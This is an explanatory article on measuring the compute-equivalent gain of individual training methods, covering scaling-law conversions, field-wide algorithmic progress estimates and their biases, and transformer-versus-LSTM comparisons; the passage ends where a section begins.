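# Measuring how much compute a single training finding is worth

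## What it means to price a training finding in compute

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much a change in method improves the training of a neural network, expressed as a multiple of computation. If the old method needs three times as much computation to match the new one's results, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. AI developers usually call the same number a compute multiplier. This measure puts different kinds of findings on one scale, from a new network architecture to a better way of filtering training text, and forecasters can combine it with figures for how fast computing budgets grow. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a match and what counts as computation.

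### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For most language models a simple approximation is good enough:

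C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, on text held out of training. A loss of 3 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so its perplexity is about 20. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent measures of progress at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,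 fitted lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss, or log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These differences look tiny, and few people know whether 0.022 is a lot, which is one reason to convert it into compute.

A scaling law makes the translation possible. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes it, loss falls predictably with more parameters, data and compute, along a power law that appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For compute, the law has this form:

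L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss, and strictly only this part gives a straight line. The exponent a sets how steeply the line falls. With a = 0.1, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the reducible loss.

The formula assumes that developers split each budget between model size and data to minimize loss, which researchers call compute-optimal training. A fuller version of the law has separate terms for parameters and data, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β (with its own constant A), and the best split then gives a compute exponent a = αβ/(α+β). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a well-known fit with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes a about 0.154. In the paper's own experiments, small transformers (the architecture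 behind nearly all current language models) gave 0.093, with different data and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before the transformer, gave 0.067.

A training run's recipe is everything the developer decides about it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) counts the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values, learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are at each stage) and other settings as the model recipe and treats the data separately, though other writers include the data. To measure what one ingredient contributes, researchers run an ablation. They remove the ingredient from the full recipe or replace it with its older version, train again, and see how much worse the result is or how much longer the changed recipe takes to reach the same loss.

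### The gain at one budget and the gain as a function

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced the term compute-equivalent gain for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Researchers first measure the performance of a model trained with compute C and no enhancement. They then measure a second model with the same compute plus the enhancement, which performs better. Finally, they estimate C′, the compute an unenhanced model would need to match the second model. The gain is C′/C. All the models should be compute-optimal, because otherwise C is not the least compute needed to reach the first model's performance.

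Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they could often set only a lower bound on how much training compute a finding was worth. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those benchmarks, the gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but nobody could tell from the published scores how much more.

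Later researchers applied the idea to training itself, where compute budgets span many orders of magnitude and a single number starts to look inadequate. Gundlach and colleagues replaced that number with a function, f, that compares an old method with a new one. The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C, at every C where the comparison makes sense. A multiplier is the value of f at one chosen budget. The function is undefined where the old method levels off and never reaches the required performance.

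If f is the same at every budget, the gain is scale-invariant, and the new method shifts the whole loss curve sideways on a logarithmic plot. If f changes with the budget, the gain is scale-dependent, and the old and new curves have different slopes or shapes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. Its compute-dependent category includes methods that have no effect or do harm at small scale and help only at larger scale.

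Davidson and colleagues point out that two ways of measuring a gain in compute can disagree. One is how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one, and the other is how much compute the new method would save while matching the old one. The two agree when the gain is the same at every scale, but not when it depends on scale. Suppose that f is 10 at a budget of 10^20 FLOP and grows with the fourth root of the budget. The new method then needs only 10^19 FLOP to match the old one at 10^20, a saving of ten times. But the old method needs about 2.15 × 10^21 FLOP to match the new one at 10^20, a factor of 21.5. Both numbers are correct, and either could be reported as "the" multiplier at 10^20 FLOP.

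The catching-up version fits the notion of effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, uses the term this way. In the example just given, a run of 10^20 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 2.15 × 10^21 FLOP relative to the old. The idea goes back at least to 2020. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they reached the capabilities of 2018. Over that period, compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and effective compute, by the paper's estimate, grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies that better methods contributed a factor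 of 25. Multiplying compute by the gain is safe only if the gain holds at the scale of the large run, and it has usually been measured at a much smaller scale.

### From a difference in loss to a multiplier

Experiments often report that a new method reached a slightly lower loss than the old one with the same compute. Turning this into a multiplier takes a few lines of algebra. Let the new method cut the reducible loss by a proportion d, so that at compute C it stands at (1 − d) × A × C^(−a). The old method reaches that level at some larger compute C′:

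A × C′^(−a) = (1 − d) × A × C^(−a)

The constant A cancels, and solving for the ratio gives

C′/C = (1 − d)^(−1/a)

For small cuts this is close to 1 + d/a. Since a is a small number, dividing by it makes small differences large.

| Exponent a | Reducible loss falls 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.22x | 1.49x | 3.38x |
| 0.05 | 1.11x | 1.22x | 1.84x |
| 0.093 | 1.06x | 1.11x | 1.39x |
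| 0.15 | 1.03x | 1.07x | 1.23x |

The same 1% improvement is worth half as much compute again on the shallowest of these curves, and only 7% more on the steepest. So two laboratories can agree completely about the loss and still disagree about the multiplier. The exponent must come from the old method's curve, because it is the old method that has to catch up. (For the saving f(C), the new method's exponent takes its place.)

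The multiplier also depends on whether the percentage refers to the whole loss or only to the reducible part, which is the loss minus the irreducible loss E. Suppose the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.97 and E is 1.9, the value that Gundlach and colleagues use. The fall is 1% of the whole loss but 2.7% of the reducible part, and with an exponent of 0.093 the multiplier is about 1.35. Using the 1% by mistake gives 1.11. An exponent fitted to the whole loss, without subtracting E, is smaller and should be paired with percentages of the whole loss. No one knows E exactly. The fits that Gundlach and colleagues collect from other groups range from 1.68 to 2.01, and varying E across that range with the exponent fixed moves the multiplier in this example from about 1.28 to 1.39.

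The same formula also converts noise into apparent compute savings. Two runs of an identical recipe with different random starting values will finish at slightly different losses. If the gap is 0.5% of the reducible loss and the curve has an exponent of 0.05, it will look like an 11% saving in compute, even though the recipe is the same. Detecting a real gain of 10% under those conditions requires repeated runs or a much less noisy measurement.

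### The choices behind every estimate

A multiplier has no meaning without its reference method. Measured against an old enough method, a field can appear to progress quickly even when its current methods are not improving relative to one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, with two older architectures. Against ordinary "dense" transformers, the gain stays at about 2x at every model size, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Against LSTMs, the gain of the same models grows by about 63% a year.

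The next choice is the compute budget, which in practice usually depends on cost. In their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues measured the multipliers at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all their variants could reach. A transformer reaches that loss with around 10^15 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude less than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP they give for a notable 2023 model. This gap doesn't matter for a gain that is the same at every scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9x to 29x within their own small experiments, and the first figure alone would not have been enough to predict the second.

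The result also depends on how performance is measured. Loss is smooth and takes little compute to measure, but it depends on the test text and the tokenizer, and it is a poor measure when the finding under study is a new dataset. Patel and Han varied the training data, so they scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. These scores are noisier than loss, so they trained with several random seeds to reduce the noise. Loss also doesn't capture changes made after pretraining, the initial phase of learning from raw text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Anthropic's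 Claude Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. A multiplier based on loss would show almost no progress among the three.

A worse problem is that the estimate can vary greatly with the researcher's choice of benchmark. Minerva was a version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from that training at 5x on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and at 1,700x on MATH, a harder set. They rightly found some of their estimates of this kind implausible. When extra pretraining barely raises the score on a benchmark, almost any improvement there looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues also warn that people who propose a method may choose benchmarks that make it look good.

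FLOP is the standard unit of compute, but researchers also count tokens, training steps, processor-hours or elapsed time, and a method can do well in one unit and badly in another. An optimizer may need fewer tokens but do more arithmetic on each. FlashAttention, a faster way to organize the transformer's central calculation, saves time but doesn't reduce the FLOP count. Sanderson and colleagues derive a gain of about 11x for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by comparing their processor-hours, 2.788 million against 30.84 million. They acknowledge that the two developers' use of different chips confounds the comparison.

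The value of a finding also depends on which computation is counted. According to the Epoch AI essay, DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute. This is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but it disappears if BERT has to be trained first.

The last choice, how much effort goes into tuning each method's settings, is perhaps the least visible in a published result. Inventors of a new method tend to spend more time tuning it than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues instead improved the older method, the LSTM, by departing from a respected earlier recipe. That recipe prescribed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing its data. Their small LSTM reached a validation loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. Subtracting the irreducible loss of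 1.9 from each and applying the conversion formula with the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 puts the value of this one setting at roughly a factor of eight in compute, though the estimate comes from a single model size. Had they followed the earlier recipe, the transformer's advantage would have looked several times larger.

To try to make the comparison fair, the paper tests eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, separately for each architecture. It acknowledges that "golden" settings nobody has found might still shrink the gaps it reports. Any such comparison seems to have this limitation, because it can only compare the best known version of each method.

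### Published models or controlled runs

Observational estimates use data from existing models. The researcher collects their training compute, performance and release dates, and works out how much less compute later models needed for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adds time to the scaling law, so that parameters and data each become more "effective" at a steady exponential rate. It estimates that efficiency across the whole field rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with an index built from many benchmarks, and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

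An advantage of comparing published models is that they are full-sized. But developers often keep their training compute secret, and models released in different years differ in many ways, so the result is a rate for all the changes combined. Davidson and colleagues instead compared two published models that differ mainly in one respect, Toolformer and GPT-3, but such a comparison relies on the other differences having little effect.

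In an experimental estimate, the researcher trains both versions and holds everything else fixed. This is the only approach that can isolate one finding, but it takes a lot of compute, so the models tend to be small. Gundlach and colleagues did their final runs in three days on eight processors, with models of at most 29 million parameters. Sanderson and colleagues used two sizes of nanoGPT, a compact program for training small transformers. The Epoch AI essay favors more experiments of this kind but more or less calls the extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues' runs to frontier budgets "heroic", since it spans about five orders of magnitude. Neither approach is clearly better. A careful small experiment should be the better guide to a change that plausibly shifts the curve sideways, but it may mislead badly about one that alters the slope.

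### Who uses the numbers

Developers need estimates of how much compute a finding is worth to decide what goes into the next large run. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) observe that predictable scaling lets engineers choose between designs and reduces the risk of very expensive training. But the Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes that look good at small scale stop looking good at large scale.

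Forecasters multiply efficiency gains by growth in physical compute to estimate how fast effective training compute is growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth in physical compute of about 4.5x a year with an efficiency gain of about 3x a year, and concludes that effective training compute is rising more than tenfold annually. These estimates also depend on how progress is measured. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) puts overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5x effective compute a year, but its guess for progress in loss alone is somewhat below 3x.

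A third use is judging whether a piece of information would advance AI capabilities if it became public. The evaluation organization METR examined AI-assisted research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki weighed a similar concern before publishing OpenAI's loss figures, which give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. For a training method, the advantage a competitor would gain from publication depends on how much compute it would save by learning of the method, and on whether it already has something just as good.

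## The field-wide trend and what it can say about one finding

Estimates of how much compute one finding saves are easier to judge against the total savings across the field. If a whole field needs 100 times less compute to reach the same performance after ten years of work, a claim that one change brought a factor of 90 needs a very good explanation. Researchers estimate these totals by comparing old and new models, without identifying what made the new ones better.

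### A fixed target in image recognition

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used AlexNet, an image classifier that drew wide attention in 2012, as its baseline. On ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the well-known later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half the arithmetic.

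The 44x figure depends heavily on details of the comparison. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30x if its developers had stopped there. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, with little effect on their final accuracy.

The choice of target accuracy may matter even more. Hernandez and Brown found a similar pace, a halving every 17 months, at one higher level of accuracy. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. They instead fitted one statistical model to published results at every level of accuracy,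 using the calendar year as a proxy for better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for ImageNet halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

### Two hundred language models and a calendar

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same idea to text. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and some evaluations of their own, and 231 of these had all the necessary information: parameters, training tokens, publication date and perplexity on one of three standard test texts. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Written out, their scaling law with its growing effective parameters and tokens is:

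N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. The fit estimates the yearly rate at which the data term of the loss shrinks with D held fixed. This rate equals β × g_D, so dividing it by β gives g_D. The published estimates are 0.036 for the shrinkage and 0.040 for β, so g_D is about 0.9 a year. The corresponding estimates for parameters are 0.004 and 0.068, so g_N is about 0.06. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, about 0.96 a year, and doubles roughly every 8.7 months. The paper's median, calculated before rounding, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. As an annual multiplier, that is 2.7x, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x.

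Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and chose among them by cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to all the models except one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for each model in turn. In their preferred version, the three test texts have separate constants A and B but share the same exponents and rates of progress. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions in which the exponents changed over time did almost as well, at 88% to 91%, so these data give little evidence on whether new methods shifted the loss curve sideways or made it steeper.

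The well-known total of 22,000x is an extrapolation for 2014 to 2023. It uses a slightly shorter halving time of 7.8 months, the median across the ten best versions of the formula. At 8.4 months, the total for the same period would be about 11,000x. At the ends of the 95% interval, it would be about 230x and about 34,000,000x. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in the dataset, and they warn that some innovations may work only at large scale while others stop helping there. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3x a year but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

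The paper states that its method cannot give reliable estimates for specific innovations and that experiments are better suited to that purpose. It does fit an extra term for the transformer, which gives a gain of 7.2x with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. The method has this limitation because its formula treats progress only as a smooth function of the date. It therefore cannot distinguish between two findings published in the same month, and the effect of a finding that arrived along with a jump in compute is hard to separate from the effect of the jump.

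### Dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from scale. The answer depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose more compute alone would cut a model's error by 10 points, better methods alone by 6, and both together by 20. If compute is counted first, it gets 10 points and methods get the other 10. If methods are counted first, they get 6 and compute gets 14. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory that Erdil and Besiroglu had already used for image models, averages each factor's share over all possible orders. Here, that gives compute 12 points and methods 8.

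The language-model version has four factors, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, bigger models account for 48.6% of the predicted improvement, more data for 32.4%, better use of data for 16.8%, and better use of parameters for 2.1%. The last two are improvements in methods, and together they account for about 19%. If the comparison starts from a 2018 transformer instead, their share falls to about 7%. Ho and colleagues found no sign that methods were improving more slowly by then, and think the more likely reason is that spending on compute had begun to grow rapidly.

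These percentages are of little use for measuring how much compute a finding is worth. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss would account for a large share of progress in a year when compute budgets stayed flat, but a small share in a year when they grew tenfold. The division between parameters and data is also uncertain. Neither yearly rate is statistically significant by itself, because a fit with a higher value for one tends to have a lower value for the other, and only their sum is reasonably stable. "Better use of data" also includes better data, since the formula cannot separate the two.

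### When developers choose their compute

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the result, because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing, perhaps in smaller experiments, how good their methods are.

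In the case of data alone, one laboratory might have a recipe that gets twice as much out of each token as its rivals' recipes do. The published record would contain its token count and loss but not this advantage. If laboratories with better recipes also tend to train on more tokens, perhaps because those with more data are also better at handling it, the fit will attribute the recipe's benefit to the extra tokens, and the estimate of the exponent β will be too high. Since the rate of progress is the yearly shrinkage divided by β, progress will look slower than it was.

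The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with a much better recipe may be able to beat its competitors with a modest dataset and see no reason to use a larger one. Low losses then appear at modest token counts, which makes extra tokens look almost useless, so the fit underestimates β and overestimates the rate of progress.

To see how large the effect could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection and simulated the losses, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

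One comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress is biased upward. Experiments that hold the methods fixed, and so leave no room for selection, give a data exponent of around 0.37, while their fit gives 0.04. If selection explains the gap, their rate is about nine times too high. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI essay.

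Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce growth from 2.7x a year to about 11% a year, and the total from 22,000x to about 3x. That total is less than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in small controlled runs, so it can hardly be right for the whole field. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested that the range of their data could be one. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. Omitting the irreducible loss could be another reason, but they found similar exponents when they included it.

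Whitfill's simplified, data-only equations give a further reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. The records determine how fast log loss fell each year, and the fit divides that fall between larger datasets and better methods. With an exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.04, dataset growth of more than about 12% a year would explain more than the entire fall, which would mean that methods had been getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large group of experts, puts the growth of training datasets at about 2.5x a year. Much of the gap between the exponents therefore probably has a cause other than selection. Selection is still a problem, though, because a bias far smaller than ninefold would matter.

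Whitfill recommends running controlled experiments or studying an event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing the quality of their methods. A delayed chip delivery might be an example.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed efficiency to differ between developers. They related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or very roughly 3.5x a year. Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61x. Even within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release period. The assumption that developers use equal methods therefore looks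 untenable, even though some of that spread must come from specialization and from errors in the compute figures, several of which are outsiders' guesses about secret models.

The shared rate is also less certain than a single figure suggests. Mertens and colleagues report separate regressions for the 122 models from major developers, and applying their conversion formula to these coefficients gives about 2.2x over the same period. For the half of those models with the most compute it gives about 51x, and for the other half about 1.7x. Each half has only 61 models, so neither result is very reliable on its own. Allowing for fixed differences between developers doesn't fully address Whitfill's objection either, because a developer's methods can improve just before it decides to train a larger model.

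### Annual rates since 2025

Most newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss, and they tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, estimates a sixfold annual gain. It measures how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. It attributes any further gain by the leading models over time to better software. Here too, the estimate comes from dividing by a small and uncertain number, in this case the slope of capability against compute. The slope is 0.20 for Llama 2, which leads to an estimate of 4x a year, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which leads to 20x. The result therefore depends heavily on twelve models, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x.

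*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that successively set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. Over 2023 to 2025, the median slope corresponds to a 16x reduction per year and a weighted average to about 60x. The paper's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

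A trend line fitted to a few record-holding models can be badly wrong. The Epoch AI essay cites OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Annualized, that is a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold. The word "catch-up" in the title also matters, because how soon followers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute differs from how much further the leaders can get with a fixed compute budget.

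Anson Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer, much lower figure of about 2.5x a year, which combines one estimate of the fall in compute needed to run models with three estimates for training. In Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

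| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, shared progress only | about 3.5x | none given |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Least compute for a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around a judgment of 20x |
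| Epoch AI, essay | Judgment covering all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimates for running and training | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

Policy documents give very different numbers depending on which of these studies they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a study from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x a year. After two years, a given capability would need a quarter of the compute at the lowest of these rates and 1/3,600 of it at the highest.

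### Post-training and distillation

Ho and colleagues' total leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Epoch AI summarizes Davidson and colleagues' estimates for single post-training methods as usually 5x to 30x. It also lists a finding by Ho and Berg that the training behind early reasoning models was worth roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. Multiplying these numbers together, or by the pretraining total, would be a mistake because the gains are often confined to certain tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900x at following instructions but nothing on many other language benchmarks. Some methods also shift compute from training to use. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers was worth more than 26x on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Developers publish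 too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable annual trend.

Distillation, in which a small model (the student) is trained on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), causes a more basic problem. As with DistilBERT, the saving disappears if the developer has to train the teacher first, but the teacher's compute can be divided among several students. Suppose a teacher takes 100 units of compute and is used to train twenty students, which take 3 units each and perform almost as well. Counting only a student's own training, as most datasets do, gives a gain of 33x. Including its share of the teacher's compute, each student takes 8 units and the gain is 12.5x. The multiplier therefore depends on how many students share a teacher, which is unrelated to how good the technique is.

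A multiplier from distillation also doesn't translate into effective compute. According to the Epoch AI essay, a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but not to reach higher ones by spending another 10^25. An ordinary gain of 33x should make both possible. Synthetic training data from a stronger model causes the same problem. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis excludes models known to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation. These savings shouldn't count toward how much compute a training method is worth, though it may be reasonable to include them when estimating how fast competitors can catch up, since stronger models will usually be available to learn from.

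### Using the total as a check

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these totals to economists' estimates of technological progress, which measure the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. Such a remainder includes everything the formula leaves out, such as better data, hidden differences between laboratories and errors in the compute figures. The paper adds that the usual formula is wrong if new methods help mainly at large scale, because part of the measured progress then depends on larger budgets.

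Although the field-wide gain of 22,000x is a remainder, it can still serve as a total against which to measure single findings. Because multipliers compound, their logarithms add, and the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. The transformer, which Ho and colleagues put at 7.2x, makes up about 20% of that logarithmic total, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A 2x finding would make up 7%, and a 1.1x finding 1%. About 105 separate improvements of 10% would be needed to reach the total.

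Hernandez and Brown's smaller total for image recognition, 44x, illustrates such a check. They discuss several innovations that probably contributed to it. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, cut the compute needed to match one 2014 design by 14x. They credit sparsity, or leaving out many of the connections, with at least 4.3x. These two gains alone multiply to 60x. With 2.1x for choosing a suitable network size and 1.8x for automated design, the product is about 228x, five times the total. Each figure may be right for its own comparison, but the comparisons had different starting points and targets. Some of the innovations probably also fix the same weaknesses, so a network that already has one gains less from the next. Hernandez and Brown warn that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

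The check is looser for language models, since the total could plausibly be anywhere from hundreds to tens of millions. The bottom-up count of 3,360x by Gundlach and colleagues falls well within that range. A claim that one new optimizer was worth 1,000x would look suspicious, because it would account for more than two-thirds of the central estimate of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the total is much too uncertain to help decide whether the optimizer was worth 1.1x or 2x, a difference that matters a great deal to a developer.

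## The transformer and mixture-of-experts: gains that grow with scale

The transformer is probably the most valuable single finding in language modeling, but estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from about 7x to several thousand. They differ partly because researchers compared it with different older systems, and partly because its advantage grows with the compute budget, so the multipliers for tiny models and for a frontier-sized budget can differ a hundredfold without either being wrong.

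An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, with learned gates controlling what the memory keeps. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the hardware cannot process the tokens of a passage in parallel. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, instead uses attention, an operation that compares each token with the tokens before it. It can process a whole training passage in parallel, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this overhead makes the transformer impractical at low compute, and that its benefits appear as models and datasets grow.

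### Estimates from translation and from published models

The earliest estimate comes from machine translation, the transformer's first application. Hernandez and Brown compared the transformer with Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based system from 2014 that took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and matched Seq2Seq's performance about 20% of the way through, a gain of 61x. The same calculation against GNMT, a Google system only a year older than the transformer, gives 9x. The smaller gain probably reflects how much LSTM-based translation improved between Seq2Seq and GNMT.

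Sanderson and colleagues took their range of 20x to 50x from the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer did at least as well as an earlier system trained with 23 times as much compute (7.7 × 10^19 FLOP). The larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly matched the ConvS2S ensemble, which used 52 times as much (1.2 × 10^21 FLOP). But that ensemble combined several convolutional networks, not LSTMs, and training several networks to pool their answers takes a lot of compute for a little more accuracy. The top of the range therefore probably overstates the gain from changing the architecture.

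*Algorithmic progress in language models* gets its 7.2x figure for the transformer from a constant in its formula that lowers every transformer's predicted loss by the same proportion. The best fit to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, was a 4.6% reduction (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%). That reduction is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 at a budget of 10^25 FLOP and by 6.6 at 10^22.

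A cut of 4.6% is worth this much only because the fitted loss curve is so shallow. Its exponents are 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for data, which combine to about 0.021 for compute. The conversion formula gives roughly 9x, broadly similar to the published median. The same cut would be worth only about 1.7x with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, and 2.0x with their LSTM exponent of 0.067.

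That comparison is a little unfair, because Ho and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss, so their 4.6% is a share of the whole loss. If the loss is 3 and 1.9 of it is irreducible, the same cut is 12.5% of the reducible part, which is worth 4.2x the compute with an exponent of 0.093 and 7.4x with 0.067. The multiplier ranges from 1.7x to 9x depending on the curve, even though the models in the dataset are the same.

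### Training both architectures at many sizes

Ho and colleagues' formula gives transformers and recurrent networks the same exponents, so it can't show whether one architecture improves faster with compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly by training transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, using the same tokenizer for both.

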